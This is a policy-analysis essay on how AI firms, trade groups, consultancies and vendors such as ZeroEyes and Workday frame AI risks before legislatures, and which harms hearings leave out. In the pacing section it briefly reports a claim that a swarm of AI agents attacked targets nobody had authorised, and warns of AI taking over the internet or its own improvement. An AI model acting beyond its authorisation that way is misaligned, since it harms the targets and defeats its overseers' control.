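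Companies that accept the premise still disagree about what follows from it, and their positions usually match what they sell or need. At a House hearing in June 2023, transcribed by Hendrix, Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts openly shared models, called open source critical to keeping the US ahead. Shahin Farshchi, a venture capitalist with money in Hugging Face, wanted public computing resources for start-ups. In May 2025 Altman, who was building huge data centres, said that investment in infrastructure was critical. Brown (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*, reported that Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD warned at the same hearing that countries unable to get American technology would adopt someone else's.

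### How far Leach's reading holds

Leach was the only coder and gives representative examples without reporting how often each theme came up or how often a witness contradicted it. Leach also began from a critical position, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that power often works by shaping what people take to be their own interests. Leach looked specifically for framings that rested on visions of technological progress or that industry dominated. Leach is open about this, but some industry framings would turn up in any hearing full of executives if a researcher looked for them.

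People outside the companies used the same language. Stuart Russell estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, the most extravagant claim about benefits that Leach quotes, and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He is unlikely to have meant this as a reason to leave the companies alone, since he had signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development.

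The order of events is also a problem for Leach's account. Leach quotes Senator Dick Durbin's list of AI's benefits as an example of a senator echoing the industry. But in the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Durbin gives that list in an opening statement, before any witness has spoken. Blumenthal also mentioned curing cancer before Altman did, and immediately went on to list disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and voice cloning. He said that his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of jobs. So at least the chair, on the first day, was still concerned with present harms.

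Senators may still pick up a company's way of talking from product launches and the news well before the company testifies. One of Durbin's examples, a website sketched on a napkin that AI turns into working code, was very similar to a demonstration OpenAI gave when it launched GPT-4 two months earlier. If companies influence senators this way, hearings are a poor place to look for that influence. Lawmakers also raise the race with China on their own. The Republican chairs who opened House AI hearings in June 2023 and September 2025 both spoke of American leadership and foreign rivals before calling on a witness.

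### Rules for uses, or rules against misuse

Leach's themes concern AI in general. Other framings pick out particular failure modes, and they lead more directly to particular laws.

Christina Montgomery of IBM told the first hearing that "AI is just a tool" and asked Congress for "precision regulation", IBM's name for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models. She wanted Congress to define which uses are high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk uses, including testing for bias, and attest that they had done so, which is a weaker duty than publishing the results. They would also have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine.

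Precision regulation is better suited to harms from a particular use, such as biased hiring, than to dangers in the model itself. A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, and someone who wants its help with a cyberattack won't fill in an impact assessment. Such a law also puts many of the duties on the organization that applies the model to hiring or lending, which is often the developer's customer.

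The misuse framing focuses on people who would use AI to do harm. In July 2023 Amodei told Blumenthal's subcommittee that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. This framing supports tests for dangerous abilities, tighter security at AI companies, and export controls on chips. It draws attention away from harms caused by customers using a product as the company intended, such as surveillance or the replacement of workers. Misuse is a real danger, and an AI company may be the first to see it, but in this framing the wrongdoer is always someone other than the company.

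### Extreme risk, and the law already on the books

In warnings of extreme future risk, the danger comes from the technology and the companies building it. Lawmakers or other witnesses sometimes prompt these warnings. At the first hearing, Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a retired professor who has founded AI companies, then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

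This framing focuses mainly on loss of control and mass-casualty attacks, which can make copyright, privacy and biased scoring seem minor. It supports licences or compulsory tests for the most capable models, and lately limits on how fast AI is developed. Not every company accepts it. Dally told the third hearing that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction".

Dally also argued that many uses of AI already fall under the laws of the sectors where people use them, such as medicine or finance. Other industry witnesses make the same case about particular laws. The head of the Consumer Technology Association told a House subcommittee that "the law is clear" on copyright and AI, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). This framing works best for harms that courts already recognise, where there is a victim, a culprit and a statute. It helps little with harms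 that are new or too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. It favours either passing no new laws or giving clearer guidance on existing ones.

Some people with no AI products to sell also support using existing law. Representative Zoe Lofgren said in 2023 that existing law could deal with some of the risks, and Dickinson prefers general law partly because hurried technology statutes are vulnerable to regulatory capture. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that Congress never properly regulated the businesses AI depends on, such as data brokers, cloud computing and search. They argue that relying on laws written for other industries adds to a "regulatory debt" that makes each later fix harder.

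### Where the companies disagree

AI companies differ sharply on licensing and chip exports. The table gives the positions that five of them took between 2023 and 2025.

| Company | Licensing | Export controls on chips |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Opposed it and wanted rules for high-risk uses | Did not raise them in its 2023 opening statement |
| OpenAI | Proposed it for the most capable models in 2023, then opposed prior approval in 2025 | Wanted other countries to adopt American chips and infrastructure as widely as possible |
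| Nvidia | Accepted it for some high-risk services, but said nobody could contain the models themselves | Opposed the Biden administration's rule on exports to more than 100 countries |
| Microsoft | Supported it for advanced models in 2023 | Asked the Trump administration to loosen that rule |
| Anthropic | Asked for compulsory testing and audits of new models | Supported that rule |

The companies' positions on export controls fit their interests closely. Nvidia expected tighter controls in April 2025 to cost it $5.5 billion, and AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion, according to Brown. Anthropic sells models, so the same controls hold back its Chinese competitors. It argued that China was using "sophisticated smuggling operations" to get chips through other countries, and that may well be true. Senators who heard only from chipmakers would probably have learned much more about lost markets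 than about smuggling.

Companies have been less specific about liability. Blumenthal opened the 2023 hearings by saying that AI companies should pay when they or their clients cause harm. Altman told senators that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, was the wrong framework for AI and that Congress needed a new one. Later that year, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued that the creators and deployers of AI should be accountable for it and not immune. Brad Smith of Microsoft praised Blumenthal and Hawley's framework as a whole, and one of its provisions would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to rely more on liability after a disaster and less on enforcement beforehand. Liability matters less to Nvidia because it sells chips rather than chatbots.

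### From licences to a light touch to slowing down

In May 2023 Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain capability level. He described an agency that could grant and revoke licences. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. He also said that new rules should not stop smaller companies and open-source projects from innovating.

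Two years later Altman asked the Senate Commerce Committee for "one federal framework that is light touch", and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules. When the chair, Ted Cruz, asked about a European-style system in which the government approves AI before release, Altman said it would be "disastrous". A licence for powerful models is a form of prior approval, so this was close to a reversal of his earlier position. The hearing barely covered several failure modes.

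In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's earlier requests, for a transparency law, chip export controls and data on jobs, were no longer enough. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

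On 30 November he turned this into an outline for Congress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements:

- compulsory risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement;
- a slower pace at the frontier generally.

He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Other executives use the race with China to argue for lighter rules, but he raises it as part of a plan for much heavier ones. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, The Next Web reported.

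Amodei says the positions moved so much because the technology changed. He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Another explanation is that executives adapt to their audience. Altman proposed licences to a Democratic chair who wanted rules, and warned against prior approval before a Republican chair who didn't. The November proposals came weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The timing fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which made its September call while the House speaker and the White House both opposed slowing down. But Altman responded favourably to that call, so politics can't fully explain OpenAI's position by then either.

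### Are the warnings sincere?

In October 2025 David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. The idea is that a large company can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams, so costly rules protect it from rivals that can't.

His complaint became more specific a year later, when a bill that he said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection to its threshold, which covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Because computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that covers only the largest companies today will cover smaller ones later. In 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the nonprofit research organisation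 RAND, had suggested a reporting threshold ten times higher.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety work to steer governments away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Their evidence includes Anthropic's 2024 comment on a California bill, which called the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and a similar argument from OpenAI in 2023. The companies run many of the tests, so a legislature that waits for the science to mature is also waiting on the companies. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests fail to protect anyone. The companies' advice may also be right, since a bad test is hard to remove once it is in a statute.

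A company could both ask for rules that burden its rivals and resist rules that burden itself. But a demand for compulsory audits, like Amodei's in November, fits poorly with the view that companies talk about safety to keep regulation voluntary. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* gives an example that better supports that view. Industry helped to lead the government's safety efforts for years, but large parts of it then fought SB 1047, the same California bill, which applied only to a narrow class of very advanced models.

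Extreme warnings can also help a company even if they don't lead to regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists three possible benefits: advertising the product as powerful, attracting investors, and drawing attention away from copyright and surveillance. A true warning could bring a company the same benefits.

Some evidence that AI companies' warnings are sincere comes from people outside the companies. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a think tank, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that some people dismissed talk of superintelligence as marketing but that the companies' leaders were "deadly serious". Matheny told the 2023 House hearing that government safety standards had helped American aviation and pharmaceuticals win customers' trust, and he thought AI firms wanted oversight partly because "it's good for their business". Companies could therefore be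 sincere about the risks and still profit from regulation. Altman also needed prompting to name his worst fear at the first Senate hearing, which seems unlikely if he had planned to frighten senators.

Amodei has replied to the charge several times. In 2025 he pointed out that a California transparency law Anthropic supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In 2026 he wrote that the company had kept arguing for regulation even when people accused it of hype or capture, and that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Anthropic also gave outside evaluators access before any law required it, which is a burden, though a smaller one than stopping work on a model would be.

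Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even genuine concern about AI is no reason to let the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei's September essay gives Karpf's argument some support. In it, Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that preserves every company's position is easiest for the leading company to accept.

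According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Sacks responded to the September essay by telling the companies that they were the frontier, so they should go ahead and slow down and stop pretending they needed permission. Any one company can slow down alone, but competitors that agree to do so together may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support. Someone worried about regulatory capture could reasonably see a government-approved agreement among the leading firms as an example of it.

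Sacks and Anthropic may be closer on the bill than the insults suggest. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, and Amodei defended the California law by arguing that it spared small ones. Their remaining disagreement is largely about where to set the threshold for coverage and who can change it as computing gets cheaper. A committee can get independent advice on those questions without deciding whether anyone is sincere.

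## How do trade associations, consultancies and product vendors describe the risks?

Most businesses with a stake in AI law buy AI tools, advise clients on using them, or sell single-purpose products, rather than build frontier models. Their witnesses seldom predict catastrophe. They often warn instead about costs that a law would impose on their members, or problems that they say their own products fix.

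### The U.S. Chamber of Commerce in New York

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has a broader membership than most trade associations, from local shops to global corporations in every industry. In October 2026 it sent the New York City Council written testimony on ten bills connected with the Council's AI hearing that month. In that testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) supported action on security, misuse and accountability in principle, but objected to most of the bills as drafted.

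| What the bills proposed | The Chamber's objection | What it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Validation by a third party before anyone may market, sell or deploy an AI system | Amounts to prior approval, and catches low-risk tools | Risk assessment and documentation for defined high-risk uses |
| Rules on chatbots and disclosure | Could catch routine software and customer service tools | Transparency, privacy protection and measures against deception |
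| A right for individuals to sue, and bounties for whistleblowers | Encourages speculative lawsuits | Clear standards and predictable enforcement |
| Incident reports and rules on deepfakes | May leave too little time to check facts, or have unintended effects | Longer deadlines, and deepfake rules aimed at actual harm |

Tomkowitz mentions deepfakes, deception and AI incidents but gives no example of an AI system harming anyone. Nearly all the detail is about how the laws might affect businesses.

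Some of these worries are serious. A council thinking of ChatGPT might define a chatbot as any software that answers questions in ordinary language, which would also cover a restaurant's booking assistant. Making the restaurant wait for an outside validator before using it would add very little to the city's safety. Several of the bills also left their standards to later rulemaking, so businesses could not tell what they would have to do or how much compliance would cost.

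The Chamber is also right that penalties can add up. The package combined civil fines, private lawsuits, bounties and possible criminal penalties. A firm that expects to win a lawsuit may still settle because defending it costs more than settling, and that gives people a reason to bring weak cases.

Another problem is that several governments regulate the same thing. A business in New York may also serve customers in New Jersey and Connecticut, and someone has to read each new set of rules and keep records. Much of that cost is fixed, so $50,000 in compliance costs would be 5% of revenue for a firm that earns $1 million a year, but 0.005% for one that earns $1 billion.

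Different rules don't always conflict, however. If one state requires a bias audit every year and another requires one every two years, an annual audit satisfies both. The burden is much greater when laws define the same term differently, or when one requires something that another forbids. Tomkowitz warns of conflicting obligations but doesn't identify two rules that a business could not obey at the same time.

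Tomkowitz also asks the Council to consider whether it needs the bills, because New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act. That law deals with severe risks from the largest developers of frontier models. It is a good reason to question new city rules on those developers, but it does much less about a small company's deceptive chatbot.

The Chamber's alternative to outside validation does not specify who would assess the risks. If the seller does it, the city loses the independent check the bill was meant to provide. The Chamber did support emergency planning and protection for employees who report public safety concerns in good faith. Those measures could help with almost any failure, including ones neither the Council nor the Chamber has thought of.

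### The House hearing of May 21, 2025

The Chamber had made a similar case to Congress the year before. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. A week later one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation. The witnesses were Sean Heather of the Chamber, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute (a free-market think tank), the venture capitalist Marc Bhargava, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry.

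Heather spent most of his five minutes on Europe. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that the EU often regulates before anyone has documented a need, and that it added new rules in its AI Act without first checking what existing law covered. He warned that the Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's global sales, and that bills in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia echoed it. He wanted Congress to take a "timeout" and supported the moratorium.

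Heather did mention the misuse of powerful AI, but as something that regulation could cause. The EU's draft code of practice would make developers disclose a lot about how their models work, and he feared that this knowledge could leak to people who would misuse it. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Heather (2025) adds that the EU's AI Office lacked strong security for the material it would hold. This is a fair point, since spies would have an obvious interest in a regulator's files on frontier models. But this was the only serious failure mode he drew on in his opening statement, and he used it to argue for less disclosure.

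Heather told the subcommittee that large companies can afford to comply with several sets of rules, while small and medium-sized ones end up locked out of foreign markets. Yet in his written testimony he criticised the EU's draft code for going easier on small firms. He argued that safety requirements should depend on the risk of the application, not the size of the company, though he accepted some exemptions as reasonable. He also suspected the EU of trying to favour its own firms over American ones. The Chamber represents both small and very large firms, and a size exemption would help only the small ones.

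Kak described very different dangers to the same members. She told them about a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot, and a grandmother in Texas who got a call from a cloned voice asking for bail money. She also described older systems that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of benefit fraud. She answered the small-business argument by saying that many small businesses are customers of AI companies, and that without consumer protection law they would be exposed to fraud and to sellers who exaggerate what their products can do.

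The Chamber deserves little credit for persuading the subcommittee's Republicans that day, because their staff had already asked in a memo two days earlier how far a "patchwork" of state laws was undermining American competitiveness and what the US could learn from the EU's "cautionary tale". R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* quotes these questions. Two Republicans also criticised the EU's law in their opening statements, before Heather spoke. The majority may have learned this framing from business groups in earlier meetings, or may have invited Heather because he already agreed with it.

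Some opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws shared the concern about a "patchwork" of rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the moratorium a giveaway to the tech industry but agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, business and consumers. She wanted Congress to pass its own protections first. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

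Richards (2025) repeated the argument for the Chamber that June, claiming that differing state laws hurt small businesses most. A year later, another Chamber executive, Marty Durbin, told the same subcommittee that fragmented AI and privacy rules could raise small firms' compliance and litigation costs, according to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*.

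Some trade associations don't see regulation as the main danger. The publishers' and broadcasters' associations that testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in January 2024 asked Congress to act, because their members stood to lose money from AI itself. Broadcasters also worried about fake videos of their presenters.

### What consultancies do

The limited public record shows that consultancies have occasionally testified, that other witnesses quote their figures, and that several have funded a parliamentary group in Britain, but it doesn't show that any of them changed an AI bill.

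The testimony comes mainly from Accenture, which helps companies adopt AI and trains their staff. Mary Kate Morley Ryan, one of its managing directors, testified to a Senate subcommittee in October 2023 and to a House subcommittee in March 2026. The Senate HELP Committee's *AI and the Future of Work* (2024) records that John Hickenlooper, who chaired the 2023 hearing, said before any witness spoke that one aim was to show there was "nothing to be afraid of in this future".

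*Building an AI-Ready America* (Ryan, 2026) presents the risk as a gap between how fast AI changes work and how fast people learn. Ryan told the House that nearly 40% of workers' core skills would need to change by 2030, and that generative AI could affect up to 40% of working hours, mostly by changing tasks instead of eliminating occupations. Ryan describes job losses as something that training can prevent, and asked for tax incentives for employers who train staff and for easier access to public training funds.

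Ryan then gave LearnVantage, Accenture's own training platform, as an example that public programmes could use or copy. More public money for training would probably bring Accenture more customers. Her advice may still be good, and employers know which skills they are short of. The hearing was also about training led by employers, so we shouldn't expect a long discussion of biased hiring software. But a committee that learned about AI and work only from this testimony would see workers' lack of skills as the problem and hear little about employers' choices to cut jobs.

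Consultancies' figures appear at more hearings than their staff do. Heather told the House in 2025 that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030. His written testimony says "up to" $15.7 trillion and credits the estimate to the consultancy PwC in a footnote, but he left out both when he spoke. At another House hearing, Thierer quoted Accenture's estimate that AI could save federal agencies up to $532 billion a year by 2028, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence*. PwC and Accenture both sell services that help organisations adopt AI. Both figures measure benefits, and neither witness offered a similar estimate of AI's harms.

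### Paying for a parliamentary group

The clearest evidence of financial support comes from the UK. All-party parliamentary groups are informal groups of MPs and members of the House of Lords with a shared interest. They have no official status and can't pass or amend laws. The group on AI, founded in 2017, holds meetings in Parliament where invited experts give evidence. An outside organisation, the Big Innovation Centre, runs it.

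Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* lists the registered funders of the all-party parliamentary group on AI. In 2017 they included three of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, PwC and KPMG), along with Barclays, BP and Oxford University. Microsoft and Oracle joined them for 2020. For the year to January 2025 the funders were Deloitte, EY, PwC, two law firms, Brunel University and the British Standards Institution. These entries give no amounts. Parallel Parliament's *Data Analytics APPG* shows that a sister group registered £72,001 for a year's support from about a dozen funders, including Deloitte, so a single firm's share was probably small.

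APPG AI (2023) said in its programme for 2023–24 that representatives of its partner organisations (the sponsors) sat on its advisory board, which met four times a year to help set the group's strategy on topics. The programme lists some sponsors that the register doesn't, such as BT and Duolingo, and omits PwC, so neither list seems to be complete.

By June 2026 the board had 20 members, listed in APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirteen worked for companies or professional firms, including Deloitte, Capgemini, OC&C and Meta. Four were academics. The others came from the British Standards Institution and from two organisations that often warn about extreme risks, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute. People with other views could also suggest topics. That year's programme included facial recognition, precarious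 work and the safety of highly capable AI.

A consultancy can describe a familiar harm from a business's point of view. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) reports remarks by Lewis Keating of Deloitte at an event in June 2025. He began with the firm's finding that only half of citizens trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. He listed chatbots that frustrate customers, recruitment tools that "people believe are biased", and prediction models that staff don't know how to use. He said these all "risk decreasing adoption".

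Keating did raise bias, but the harm he described was to the adoption of AI. A company could reduce that harm by persuading people that its tool is fair, which wouldn't help a person the tool had wrongly rejected. Keating also asked for more openness about what data a system uses and how anyone can check its results, and that would help the rejected person too.

Other speakers raised risks he left out. Dawn Butler, the MP hosting the event, talked about medical research based largely on white men, which could lead AI systems to serve women and people of colour badly. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, mentioned people unfairly losing out on jobs and announced closer scrutiny of automated recruitment.

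### Selling the remedy for deepfakes

A vendor that testifies about a risk often has something to sell that would reduce it. At the House hearing in May 2025, a member asked Bhargava for successful examples of "sandboxes", where companies try out new technology under supervision. He described Hippocratic AI, a maker of software for nurses that his firm had invested in and that had people in the room. The chair then said he would like to see how far along the product was.

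The Senate held a hearing on election deepfakes in April 2024. That January, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Three of the four witnesses ran companies that sell detection software. One of them, Zohaib Ahmed, ran Resemble AI, which also sells synthetic voices that can be used to make such calls.

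These executives knew how cheaply someone can clone a voice and how hard it is to recognise the result by ear, which few election officials could have explained. Their expertise also made detection a natural remedy for senators to consider, but detection can fail. A detector typically estimates the probability that a recording is synthetic, and someone has to choose the score at which to label it fake. If the threshold is low, the software will label some genuine recordings as fake, which a candidate caught on tape could use to deny real misconduct, while a higher threshold lets more fakes through. Accuracy can also drop when a new voice generator comes out, and customers then need an update from the vendor.

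There is little sign that the vendors changed the law. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework had already called for watermarks or similar disclosures on deepfakes. The main Senate bill on the subject, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, also dates from 2023. It would have banned people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election, but would not have required anyone to buy a detector. A Senate committee approved it a month after the hearing, but it never got a floor vote in that Congress.

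### Gun detection in Kansas

ZeroEyes came much closer to writing its own product into law. Military veterans founded the company after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Its software looks for guns in security camera images. When it flags something, company staff check the image and alert the school and the police if they believe the threat is real.

In 2024 Kansas legislators approved up to $5 million in grants for schools to buy gun-detection software that met a list of conditions. The Associated Press reported in May of that year that only ZeroEyes met all the conditions, and that the company had promoted them to the lawmakers. An early version of the measure named ZeroEyes, and the final version removed the name but kept the conditions. The table compares the main conditions with the two obvious ways such software can fail.

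| Condition in the Kansas measure | False alarms | Missed weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The software has a patent | Not covered | Not covered |
| The federal government has designated it as anti-terrorism technology | Indirectly, since federal reviewers consider whether a product works | Indirectly, for the same reason |
| At least 30 states already use it | Not covered | Not covered |
| It recognises three broad classes of firearm, 300 subclasses and 2,000 variations | Not covered | Partly, since it sets a range of guns but no minimum success rate |

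False alarms are a serious problem because guns almost never appear on school cameras. If a school had 100 cameras and the software checked one image per second from each for eight hours a day, it would check 2.88 million images. If it wrongly flagged one image in a million, it would raise about three false alarms a day. Human reviewers should catch most of these, but not all. In December 2025 ZeroEyes alerted a Florida middle school to a gun that turned out to be a student's clarinet, and the school went into lockdown. The company denied that it had made an error.

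Cameras can also miss real weapons. The software can't find a gun in a bag or one that no camera has in clear view. In January 2025 a rival company's system failed to detect the gun that a student used to kill a classmate at a Nashville high school, because the cameras weren't close enough to get a good image. A requirement to recognise 300 kinds of firearm doesn't address these limits.

ZeroEyes told the Associated Press that it wasn't paying legislators to write it into bills, and that legislators who wrote it in were doing the right thing. Kristey Williams, the Republican who chaired the House committee on school budgets, argued that student safety couldn't wait for normal bidding and said she knew of no alternative. Jason Stoddard, who chaired a national council of school safety directors, liked the technology but didn't consider it the priority for most schools. Money tied to one product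 can't pay for door locks, radios or security staff.

Governor Laura Kelly struck the provision with a line-item veto, which left schools free to spend the money on other safety measures. Other states also set conditions that favoured ZeroEyes, which appeared to be the only firm that qualified under 2023 laws in Michigan and Utah. Missouri passed similar grants in 2024. Iowa legislators amended their bill to give competitors until July 2025 to get the federal designation. The amendment made the market fairer but didn't limit false alarms.

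### Workday and automated hiring

Workday sells software for recruiting and managing staff, so it has a great deal at stake in laws on automated hiring. Josh Lannin, one of its vice presidents, told senators at the October 2023 hearing that nearly a quarter of US job openings that April had gone through its platform, and that its tools "enrich but don't replace human judgment". His spoken statement didn't mention discrimination by hiring software, though he said hiring for skills had helped Workday find candidates it might otherwise have overlooked. In his written testimony, he warned that relying too much on college degrees can screen out qualified people.

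Lannin offered the Senate model legislation on labour market data. In the states, Workday was promoting a model law on AI itself. The Record, a news site, obtained the company's proposal and found that text in several state bills matched parts of it. Microsoft and other technology companies also offered guidance in some states, but observers told the site that Workday was especially active and influential. Civil liberties and workers' rights advocates were alarmed that a company selling hiring tools had been so successful in shaping the rules for those tools.

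Workday publicly supported California's AB 2930, introduced in 2024. The bill would have required companies to assess the impact of their tools before releasing them, and barred them from deploying a tool if the assessment found discriminatory results. It therefore addressed biased rejection and would have imposed real duties on Workday. An earlier version had failed in 2023 amid broad industry opposition, so Workday seems more willing to accept regulation than most of the businesses involved.

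As introduced, AB 2930 applied only to tools that made an important decision about someone or were a "controlling factor" in it. If an employer's software ranked 500 applicants and a recruiter read only the top 20, the employer could argue that the recruiter was in control, even though the ranking had in effect rejected the other 480. The phrase "controlling factor" suits Workday's position that a human always makes the final decision, though Workday's support for the bill doesn't prove that it wrote the phrase.

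CDT (2024), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, identifies protections missing from every automated-hiring bill introduced in 2023. One was a requirement that employers show more than a correlation between a tool's scores and job performance. Software might learn that people who live near the office tend to stay in their jobs longer, and then mark down everyone from a distant neighbourhood. Even if the correlation were real, it would not show whether someone can do the job, and using it could exclude an ethnic group concentrated in that neighbourhood.

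The same problem affects Workday's defence in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit accusing its screening tools of discrimination. According to Jewish World Review's *AI discrimination*, Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools don't make hiring decisions, and that it doesn't train them to use or identify protected characteristics. Even if all of that is true, the tools might still disadvantage a protected group through related facts, such as a graduation year that reveals a person's age. The public mostly lacks the evidence to tell whether they do. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that the court has let discrimination claims against Workday go ahead, which could extend liability from employers to their software vendors.

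Legislators narrowed AB 2930 to employment in August 2024, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then shelved it without a final vote. In 2026 the California legislature sent the governor another bill on AI decisions at work. A draft of the most comprehensive federal AI bill would let states keep regulating AI in employment, though it would preempt some of their other AI laws.

Hiring bills may also become narrower for reasons other than vendor influence. Bloomberg Government's *States Pivot to Narrower AI Hiring Regulations* (2025) reported that state bills could narrow because of pressure from the Trump administration, which had ordered agencies to withhold AI-related funding from some states with laws it considered obstructive. A legislator trying to protect a federal grant may cut the same clause that a vendor would advise cutting.

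## Which failure modes go unmentioned, and does the choice of witnesses change that?

To judge what a hearing left out, one needs a list of what could have come up, and the witnesses shouldn't be the ones to supply it. The AI Risk Repository at MIT is probably the fullest public list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks, collected from 74 existing frameworks and sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, say they built it because people who discuss AI risks often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same one. This happens in hearings too. A senator who asks whether a chatbot is "safe" may mean that it won't encourage a child to self-harm, while the executive who answers may mean that it won't help anyone make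 a virus.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) explains that the list updates an earlier taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. MIT's researchers added a domain for AI systems that fail or pursue the wrong goals. The list draws on 74 frameworks, so it is unlikely to omit a harm just because one company overlooked it, but the test would still miss a harm that nearly all the frameworks omit.

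### A coverage test

Anyone with a transcript can run the test by following these rules:

1. Mark a domain when a speaker names something in it as a harm that AI causes or could cause. Praise and technical description don't count.
2. Record whether a witness or a lawmaker raised it.
3. If someone mentions a harm only to wave it away, record that separately.
4. Put deliberate deception, such as a deepfake meant to fool voters, under "malicious actors", and accidental falsehoods under "misinformation".
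5. Ignore the subdomain "governance failure", because every hearing on AI law would score on it. Count an AI race only if the speaker says that racing makes AI less safe.

The rules have several weaknesses. One sentence in a ten-hour hearing gets the same mark as an hour of argument, and a hearing with many speakers will get more marks than one with four. Some harms fit two domains, such as a chatbot helping someone plan a shooting, which could be toxic content or misuse by a malicious actor. The domains are also broad. One includes discrimination, hate speech and violent content, so a hearing can get that mark without anyone mentioning discrimination.

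The marks below come from opening statements, official notices, published summaries, and accounts by reporters and participants. "Not found" means that these sources contain no mention of the harm, which is weaker evidence than a complete transcript would give. The marks would be more reliable if two people coded the transcripts separately and compared results. This would be easy for the New York hearing, because BetaNYC offers a free transcript with all 830 speaker turns and a file of how long each person talked. "Lawmakers" includes New York's Public Advocate, an elected official who can introduce bills in the Council but has no vote.

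| MIT domain | Senate Commerce Committee, May 2025: four company executives | Senate "Insiders' Perspectives", September 2024: former insiders and researchers | New York City Council, October 2026: four companies, former employees, civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | The chair brought it up to dismiss it | Not found | Lawmakers (chatbots that helped people plan violence) |
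| Privacy and security | Lawmakers | Witnesses (weak security at OpenAI) | Lawmakers |
| Misinformation | Lawmakers | Not found | Not found |
| Malicious actors | Lawmakers (deepfakes) | Witnesses (biological weapons, election deepfakes) | Lawmakers (scams, sexual images) |
| Human-computer interaction, such as dependence on chatbots | Lawmakers (relationships with AI) | Not found | Lawmakers (suicides) |
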